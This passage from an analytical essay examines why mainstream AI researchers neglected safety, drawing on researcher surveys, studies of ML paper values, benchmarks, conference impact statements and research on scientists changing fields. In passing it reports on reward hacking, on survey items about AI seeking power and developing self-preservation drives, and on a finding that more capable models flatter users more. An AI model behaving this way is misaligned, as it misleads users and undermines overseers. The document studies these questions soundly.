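Perhaps many researchers didn't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 replies. Two-thirds came from academics and about a tenth from AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about shared subsidiary goals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Even with the alignment problem, a third had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

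But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what Omohundro argued. Specialists are also unfamiliar with many other topics. About 40% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, which machine-learning textbooks cover.

Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, because the ten or so safety researchers in the sample would produce some of the pattern by themselves, and people who are already worried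 have more reason to read about the subject. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the claim that the risks are overstated, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field also tested the idea more directly in a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell on alignment, and another was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's text should have raised concern more than the news article did. But only 87 people remained by that stage, so each text had about 22 readers, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Respondents also read for only five minutes, which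 is a weak test of how knowing the literature would change their views.

In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These objections came from interviews in 2022, in which Vael Gates presented standard arguments for AI risk to around 100 AI researchers. Field used a language model to extract the most common objections from 42 of the transcripts.

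Yet 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought these risks were overstated, at least 20% must have held both views.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that the disagreement was more about whether AI systems would seek power than about whether they would misread their instructions. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. That is the first half of Bostrom's argument, and reward hacking is a familiar example of it. Respondents were more doubtful about the second half, that such systems would take actions to gain power. Of the eleven traits they were asked about, this was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

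Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. In the survey as a whole, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so a fair number of researchers probably took the risk seriously themselves but thought other people were worried because they misunderstood the field. Gieryn's account of boundary work would lead us to expect this. Another, more innocent explanation is that much public worry does come from films.

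### Support for safety research, and doing it

Support for more safety research has grown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that 48% of respondents in the 2016 AI Impacts survey wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 12% wanted less. By 2023, 70% wanted more.

Nearly all of this change had happened by 2022, yet researchers had not become noticeably more worried or come to expect advanced AI much sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Perhaps researchers favoured safety research more because they now had a better idea of what it was. The survey's definition included work on making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, which many of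 them would have considered worthwhile anyway.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents' forecast for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Their median estimates of extinction risk didn't change, and support for safety research rose only slightly. Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the danger in the same period, but most researchers seem to have changed only their timelines. This is some evidence against the idea that progress in AI will by itself persuade the field to take safety seriously, although a 5% risk is more urgent if it is thirteen years closer.

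Even the new dates were probably too late. The pooled forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance that within 22 years AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but AI systems are already proving important new theorems. Researchers who put off safety work because they thought they had plenty of time were relying on forecasts like this.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the alignment problem, summarising Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

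Respondents who gave this answer had accepted the argument but were working on something else. Some may have believed that useful work would have to wait for more capable machines, and others that their skills were better suited to another topic. The survey data can't distinguish between these reasons. Believing that alignment is no more valuable than other AI problems is a reason not to drop everything for it, but a problem of equal value still deserves about as many researchers as the others have, rather than a handful.

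Respondents can also, without giving up their own projects, say that society should give safety research more priority. They may therefore sincerely want more of this research and still face the volunteer's dilemma.

The gap between researchers' opinions and their work also exists outside safety. In the survey of language-processing researchers, 67% agreed that most research published in their own field was of dubious scientific value. Respondents underestimated this share by 19 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they think the community doesn't value it. If so, a field could keep neglecting a topic that most of its members privately care about.

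Michael and colleagues also collected evidence on whether this had happened with advanced AI, by asking respondents to guess what their colleagues would say. If researchers had been hiding their concern from each other, the guesses should have been too low. But 58% agreed that understanding human-level AI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents guessed a similar split. Their guesses were far off on another question, where they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17% did. So the method can detect a false impression of what colleagues believe, and in 2022 it showed none about the importance of human-level AI.

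Who makes the case, and how, also seems to matter. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material by their peers that was more technical and less philosophical. Field's own respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four. This preference could reflect prejudice against outsiders or sensible trust in people who know the systems. Either way, it helps explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reached researchers whom Bostrom's book had not.

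### Hype, funding and the years before the surveys

None of this shows what AI researchers believed in 2000, but interviews about the field's culture offer some indirect evidence. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, which also includes a history of the field since 1955. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research, because people come to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver. But many admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to win over investors and secure funds.

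Some of the AI researchers interviewed evidently did not hold hopeful claims to the same standard as warnings. They disliked inflated expectations in public debate but added to them when applying for money. This is modest evidence of boundary work, though a slightly optimistic grant proposal is a much smaller exaggeration than a mistaken prediction of human extinction would be, and the interviewees were candid about exaggerating.

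Galanos's history suggests another reason for the early silence. AI began with the aim of building machines that think like people, but funders mostly wanted industrial or military applications, and the field gradually narrowed to what they would pay for. Some interviewees still adapted their proposals to whatever governments were supporting. If that was also true in the 1990s, researchers had a financial reason not to discuss machines more capable than people, whether hopefully or fearfully. In that case, many may have had no opinion on Good's argument because their work didn't require one.

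Twenty-five interviews in one country, conducted nearly two decades after Yudkowsky founded his institute, can't establish that researchers were already fitting their topics to the available grants. But if they were, they would not have needed to be convinced of the danger before applying for a safety grant, which would explain why money drew in established researchers so quickly after 2015.

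## Studies of what machine-learning papers value and cite

Researchers give up nothing by saying in a survey that society should do more about AI safety. Their papers are better evidence of what the field rewards, because researchers emphasize what they expect referees to value.

### What influential papers claim for themselves

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and noted sentence by sentence which qualities the paper presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them, ending with 59 values and more than 3,500 annotated sentences.

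Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers. Generalisation (working on data the system hasn't seen), building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty each appeared in more than three-quarters. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About two-thirds didn't mention any need in society that the research might serve. Two of the 100 mentioned that the work could do harm, and only one of those discussed the harm.

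Coding sentences for values takes judgement, and after correcting for chance, the annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained. They agreed more on whether it discussed harm. The study's larger weakness is its lack of a comparison group. Famous papers in statistics or chemistry may mention harm just as rarely, since authors have limited space and use it for their results. The omission is therefore a fair guide to what these authors thought would get a paper accepted, but not to what they believed. Of the values on the study's list, a 2008 paper on Good's question would have offered novelty and little else.

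### How a score came to organise the field

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and publication data to trace how performance came to count for so much. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the main patron of American AI was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It gave a few leading laboratories two or three million dollars a year and asked for little in return. Applicants were supposed to explain the military value of their projects, but Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled that the agency's staff found their explanations so weak that they wrote them themselves. Some programme managers couldn't follow the science and judged a talk partly by how nervous the speaker looked.

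This system gave researchers plenty of freedom to study Good's question. Feigenbaum described meetings at which twenty or thirty grant-holders, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. Nothing in Koch and Peterson's history suggests that any of them proposed a project on controlling the machines they hoped to build. The demand for measurable results can't explain why researchers didn't take up the question in those years, and pressure to please a funder can't explain it for this favoured group.

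The freedom ended as AI failed to deliver what its leaders had promised. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed making researchers compete. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not been given before, and the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. At the first competition, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built from hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams, the statistical approach won easily, although linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Such competitions spread to other parts of AI and became known as benchmarks.

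According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a typical benchmark has a task, a shared dataset with some examples held back for testing, a measure of success, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the task is to identify handwritten digits, and the measure is the share of digits a program identifies correctly.

This arrangement makes progress easy to judge. A funder doesn't have to understand a method to see that it makes fewer errors, and a referee can look for the best number in a table. This ease of judgment became more valuable as the field grew. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered language-processing conferences where everybody knew everybody. They dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the community was growing too fast for that to continue. Yudkowsky founded his institute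 in the same period. A researcher who took up his question then would have had no score to report, at a time when scores were becoming the usual way to show progress.

Koch and Peterson say that a record score eventually became a necessary condition for publication at the main conferences. Taken literally, that is too strong, because about a tenth of the papers at NeurIPS in 2020 were classed as theory. But a lower chance of acceptance can be enough to steer researchers away from problems without a score. Suppose a doctoral student needs three accepted papers and has time for six submissions. If each has an even chance of acceptance, the student succeeds about 66% of the time. If the chance is one in four, because referees can't tell whether work on an unscored problem is any good, that falls to about 17%. Halving the chance of acceptance for each paper cuts the student's chance of finishing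 by about three-quarters, so a conscientious supervisor would advise against the topic even if they thought it important.

There is also a strong case for benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the ethical objections to them but calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Benchmark results settled disputes that decades of argument had not, in favour of unfashionable ideas, first statistical speech recognition and later neural networks. This made AI more open to outsiders' methods, but someone else still chose the task, at first DARPA and later often a company. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years. No one could have entered a method for controlling a machine more capable than people, because there was no such machine to test it on.

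Machine-learning conferences have recently made more room for papers without benchmark results. NeurIPS and ICML both accept position papers, which argue for a view. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) gives "ML safety should be a mainstream research agenda" as a model example of one type of position paper. NeurIPS (2026) also has a category for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper, which might have suited Omohundro's work in 2008. However, NeurIPS expects most submissions to fall into the general category, and *Position* (2026) still criticizes the field for often judging work by benchmark numbers.

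### Asking authors about consequences

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to make authors think about harm by requiring every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, at more than 4,300 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Authors could reply that the question didn't apply to them, and they did so in about 10% of all papers and a quarter of theory papers.

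A year later the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. They said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers and found that 33% discussed impact. They then read 231 of these closely. Although the organisers had asked about harms, 36% discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. Authors often attributed the danger to malicious users or bad data. Only 11% suggested a way to reduce the harm, and 2% had put one into practice.

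The consequences of research rarely determined whether NeurIPS accepted it. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 went to ethics advisers and the conference rejected four of those. Liu and colleagues write that the rules did not yet allow the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. The rules allowed this from 2021, but the organisers described the ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

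ICML later introduced an impact statement too, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). NeurIPS's version has stayed mild. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they should consider negative effects but didn't need to discuss them in a separate section. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its datasets track that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. The aim, a sensible one, is to avoid punishing authors for candour. But *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that a long checklist teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

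Before the conference required a statement on consequences, hardly any of the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned harm. In 2020 about nine in ten authors wrote something about consequences, and a third did when the statement became optional. These figures measure different things, since a 2020 statement could mention only benefits. Still, they suggest that much of the earlier silence was convention, which a rule could change within a year. Neither study shows that anyone chose a different project because of the requirement. Authors typically write the statement after finishing the research, so a conference is badly placed to redirect it. A funder or supervisor can ask about consequences before the work begins.

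### When safety gets its own scores

Kuhn's account suggests that giving safety problems their own benchmarks is a more promising way to use the reward system. Many now have them, and in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that wouldn't improve anyway with ordinary progress in AI.

The researchers gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that these combined scores differed as much as possible between models. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in all the test results. The researchers then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark.

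An invented example with five models shows how the comparison works.

| Model | Capability | Safety test 1: avoiding false answers | Safety test 2: resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 35 | 42 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 66 |
| E | 80 | 78 | 50 |

Each model has a rank from 1 to 5 in each column, and *d* is the difference between its capability rank and its safety rank. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models. On the first safety test, only C and D change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On the second, Σ*d*² is 36 and the correlation is −0.8. A company that trained a bigger model without doing any safety research could expect a better result on the first test and a worse result on the second.

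The real figures cover almost the same range. The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. It was 78% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions intended partly for research on supervising systems more capable than people. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average. The main tests of social bias had low correlations with capability. The correlation for resistance to flattery was −67%, meaning that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

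Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, which can happen without bad faith. One bias benchmark includes a set of easy questions as a contrast to the real test, and Google DeepMind reported results on the easy questions as a measure of safety.

These correlations could also arise because the companies with the most capable models spend the most on making them safe. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability. The implications are less clear. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, that is good news and supports Garfinkel's point that ability and good behaviour are hard to separate, but it also means that this kind of truthfulness needs little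 extra help from safety researchers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for today's much stronger systems.

The finding complicates what Kuhn's prediction implies for redirecting a field. Benchmarks make a safety problem easier for mainstream researchers to take up, but the easiest problems to take up are those where the usual methods already raise the score. A field could adopt many such problems without changing direction much.

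### Safety and ethics as separate circles

Safety researchers might have found natural allies among the AI ethics researchers already at mainstream conferences, who criticised AI's harms and worked chiefly on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then drew a network linking people who had written together. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

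They report that 83.1% of ties fall within one group. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the groups lowers each group's figure but is counted only once in the total. There were about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the groups. If the same people had kept the same number of ties but chosen their partners without regard to topic, about half the ties would have fallen within a group.

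The separation is real, but the method exaggerates it. The method labels authors using the same papers that link them, so two people who have only written with each other will always have the same label. Any two research topics would therefore look somewhat separate, and Roytburg and Miller give no comparison figure for another pair, such as vision and language. The calculation also works only for two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. It apparently leaves these people out or assigns them to one group.

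The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller treat this as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of it reflects scientific collaboration's dependence on a few prolific people. Their evidence on distance is stronger. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other through five or fewer ties, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

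Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to a disagreement about priorities. Many ethics researchers think that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers may find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. Because the data begin in 2020, they can't show whether the two groups were ever united. But they show that concern about harm from AI was not enough to make people inside the field join the outsiders.

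### The same field, or the same name?

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, is the strongest challenge in the literature to the claim that AI safety began outside mainstream AI research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from eleven influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this as evidence that AI safety belongs to the older tradition of safety engineering.

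This seems right as a description of what journals and conferences publish under these words, but it is weak evidence about how AI safety began. The search stopped in November 2023 and left out the forums where much of the early discussion took place, so it had little chance of finding the outsiders. A search for "robust" will also bring in work from a long tradition in statistics that is independent of worries about superintelligence. If AI safety means controlling machines more capable than people, most of the 383 papers belong to a different field.

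One of the eleven papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed references is "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented at ICML in 2000, the year Yudkowsky founded his institute. It described how a program could work out what somebody is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Ng and Russell didn't offer it as protection against dangerous machines, and Ng later dismissed that worry. But learning people's goals from their behaviour became one of the main ideas in alignment research. Mainstream AI researchers, the people best equipped to start the field, were therefore already building some of its tools when outsiders began to organise around the problem. This counts against the claim that the field had to start outside.

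### How many papers and people

Roytburg and Miller's data also give a recent count of safety research, and it varies greatly with the definition.

| What counts | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers | Authors | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms only | 2,874 | 2.8% | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Safety terms, with or without ethics terms | 3,483 | 3.4% | 13,426 | 3,561 |
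| Safety or ethics terms | 6,442 | 6.3% | 20,690 | 4,564 |

Counts of people in AI safety range from 1,233 to nearly 21,000, so a writer can make the field look tiny or thriving by choosing which to cite. The larger count includes every student who helped with a single paper on bias. Requiring two papers gives a better idea of who works in the field regularly, but it excludes newcomers, who are numerous in a growing field.

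All these figures leave out work that never reached a conference, such as company reports and forum posts, and the data stop before the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. They therefore probably miss much of what the frontier companies do. They also include safety papers unrelated to losing control of AI, because Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys covering all five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including how systems cope with unfamiliar data. To count the people working on the founders' question, someone would have to ask researchers why they chose their topic, because keywords can't show this.

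## Large-scale studies of scientists who change direction

Ngo claims that established researchers have much more to lose by taking up a new field. Large databases of papers and grants offer a better test of this claim than the early documents do. Economists and other researchers have used them to study how scientists fare when they change topic, how much money it takes to move them, and who enters a subfield after its leading scientist dies. Most of this evidence comes from science in general or from biomedicine, so it is a guide to what usually happens but only indirect evidence of what AI researchers did.

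### The pivot penalty

In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each new paper was from its author's earlier work. On average, papers have less impact the further their authors move from earlier work, a pattern they call the "pivot penalty". *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as "The pivot penalty in research".

The measure uses the journals that a paper cites. For each researcher, Hill and colleagues worked out what share of past citations went to each journal, then did the same for the new paper. If *a* is the list of past shares and *b* the list of new ones, the size of the pivot is

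1 − Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, which makes the pivot 0. When the lists have no journal in common, the pivot is 1.

Suppose 80% of a researcher's past citations went to journal A, 20% to journal B and none to journal C. The new paper sends 20% of its citations to A, none to B and 80% to C. Only A appears in both lists, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The squared shares in each list add up to 0.68, so the denominator is also 0.68. The similarity is about 0.24 and the pivot about 0.76. The researcher still cites a familiar journal, but most of the new paper's citations go to one they had not cited before.

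Nature Asia (2025) reports that the main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations. Hits made up 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest. If the size of the pivot made no difference, both figures would be close to 5%. The researchers found a similar pattern in 1.7 million US patents. They also found that the disadvantage of larger pivots had grown over five decades and held across fields and career stages.

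At the raw rates, a researcher who always stays close to earlier work would average about 3 hits in 40 papers, and one who always moves as far as possible would average 0.9. If each paper's success were independent of the others, the first researcher would have about a 5% chance of never having a hit, and the second about a 41% chance.

These figures don't show how much a particular researcher would lose by moving, because a simple comparison of movers and stayers combines people who move for different reasons and at different career stages. People who move far may already be struggling, or they may choose topics with few readers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that in roughly the first twelve years of a career, productive scientists switch topics less than others do. One possible reason it gives is that some people switch often because they find an area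 uninteresting or too difficult. Later in a career, the more productive scientists switch more.

Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same researcher, and the ones further from that person's earlier work still did worse. So the penalty doesn't exist only because weaker researchers move more often. But a researcher might move in a bad year, after losing a grant or running out of ideas, and the effects of that bad year would then be mistaken for effects of the move.

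Larger pivots also went with fewer citations among papers in the same journal, so newcomers having to place equally good papers in less prominent journals can't fully explain the difference. Referees had presumably thought these papers good enough for the same readers. Either the newcomers' work was weaker in ways that referees missed, or readers paid less attention to people they didn't know. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but a field loses much more by ignoring people because they are unfamiliar than by ignoring weak papers.

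The headline figures cover only published papers, so they miss researchers who changed direction and then couldn't get their work accepted. Preprints, which researchers post before a journal has accepted them, include some of these failures. The further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less likely their preprints were to be published.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave many scientists a reason to change topic that was unrelated to how their own research was going. Nature Asia reports that work on COVID-19 generally had high impact because people wanted the information, but that its impact fell sharply the further researchers had moved from their original fields. Demand for the research raised the rewards for newcomers but did not remove their disadvantage. But scientists still chose whether to switch, so the pandemic was not a randomized experiment.

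In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee praised the paper's data and breadth but thought the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

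The objection about timing seems the most important for someone considering a permanent change of field. The measure compares each paper with the author's own past work, so a person who moves and stays will soon have past work in the new area. Suppose a researcher's first five papers after a move each have a 2.2% chance of being hits and the next 35 each have a 7.4% chance. They can expect about 2.7 hits, against 3.0 for someone who never moved. This loss is small over a career, provided the mover becomes as good at the new subject as the people already working on it, which is not guaranteed.

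At the raw rates, the chance of at least one hit among the first five papers falls from 32% to 11%. That drop matters much more to a junior researcher, who may have to find a job based on those five papers, than to a professor with a permanent post, who can wait for better years.

Other studies also suggest that changing direction hurts researchers most early in their careers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that papers by biomedical researchers who were one standard deviation more specialised received about 25% more citations. This reward shrank as careers went on, though it never became a loss. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that changing discipline by the average distance lowered applicants' chance of admission to doctoral programmes by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The penalty looked about three-quarters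 smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though in the main analysis this difference could easily be due to chance.

The pivot penalty therefore helps explain why a doctoral student in 2000 wouldn't take up Good's question, but it does little to explain why no tenured professor built a lasting research effort around it.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A funder can try to compensate researchers for changing direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside money for calls for proposals on particular topics, often ones it thinks researchers have neglected.

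Myers compared the text of each call with what scientists had already published. His algorithm treats two documents as similar if they share many terms, and gives more weight to rare terms. He then looked at who applied to which call. There were about 140,000 possible applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, but only about one pairing in 1,800 led to an application.

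Scientists' choices about which funding calls to apply for show how they weigh money against similarity to their past work. Suppose the value of applying, *V*, depends on the money available, *p*, and on the call's similarity to the scientist's past work, *s*. For each small unit of similarity a scientist gives up, the money has to rise by (∂*V*/∂*s*)/(∂*V*/∂*p*) to keep the call equally attractive. Myers estimated how strongly each factor affected the decision to apply, accounting for the competition applicants could expect.

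He found that scientists valued a next project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. One of his examples starts from a trial of Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, and a project one standard deviation closer would be something like a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An outsider would hardly notice the difference, but by this estimate a funder would have to offer four times as much for the first project to make it equally attractive.

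In practice the NIH offered nothing close to that. Among applicants in the same research area and period, winners of the targeted calls received only about 9% more funding in their first year than winners of open competitions. The calls seem to have worked mainly by finding people who were already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic affected the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

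The fourfold figure may overstate the money needed to offset distance alone. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill gaps in what the agency funded, so scientists probably disliked some of the topics for other reasons. If the agency offered more money for the least attractive topics, money would appear to matter less than it does. Laboratory equipment also gives biologists a reason to stay with their topics, since a single piece often costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist who took up Good's question in 2000 would have given up accumulated skill but hardly any equipment.

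Myers also studied whether the winners stayed with their new topics. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. But *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, his 2019 summary, reports that both effects disappeared after four to five years. He added that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

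A grant that ends after a few years may therefore change what a scientist works on for a while without redirecting their career. The money isn't necessarily wasted, because Myers also found signs that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. Four years of work may be enough for a funder that wants a result on a particular disease, but a funder that wants a new field needs scientists to stay in it after the grant ends.

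The Future of Life Institute's first grants for AI safety averaged about $190,000 per team. If AI researchers resemble biologists, we should expect grants of that size to attract people who could treat safety as an extension of their existing work. This would help explain Conitzer's grant for work on how AI systems might make ethical decisions. An AI professor could start on that subject at once, while the founders' question about machines more capable than people was far from ordinary AI research.

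The same evidence suggests that a funder in 2000 could have approached the few AI researchers whose work was already close to safety, without needing to redirect the average one. Ng and Russell published their method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour that year, and a modest grant might have persuaded one of them, or a student, to apply it to the control of advanced machines. Nobody seems to have offered such a grant, so we can't know whether they would have accepted.

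### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slow to accept radical ideas. Ngo suggested this when he said that existing paradigms shape their thinking, and it is a natural reading of the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The paper instead examines whether a leading scientist's presence affects what other people choose to work on.

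The researchers identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, using criteria such as citations, grants, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. About two-fifths died suddenly. Those who died had worked in 3,076 narrow subfields, which the researchers compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

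The case of Ira Herskowitz, an eminent yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003, illustrates the method. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to find 72 other papers on closely related subjects and treated these as a subfield. The algorithm uses keywords, titles and abstracts and ignores who cites or works with whom, so the selection isn't skewed towards the star's friends. For comparison, they chose other papers from the same journal and year by stars who survived, including one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz.

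They then compared how publication in each group changed after the death, a method called difference-in-differences. If papers fall by 10% in a subfield whose star has died but by 18% in the comparison subfields, the first has done relatively well. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes it more believable that the deaths caused the later difference between them.

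After a star scientist died, their coauthors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while non-coauthors published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase was enough to offset the coauthors' decline. The changes in non-coauthors' output also show that the added papers were unusually successful.

| Long-run citations of the paper | Change after the star's death |
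|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three citation rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for the top 1% is also fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of about 17% to 61%, but the overall pattern is clear.

The growth came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. Few of these scientists were beginners. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and the increase came entirely from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions in which new ideas became prominent without necessarily displacing the star's.

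It seems more likely that outsiders had decided not to compete with someone so prominent than that the stars had been rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel, and another three had edited journals. The increase was about 13% where the star had more citations than the median star and about 4%, indistinguishable from zero, where the star had fewer.

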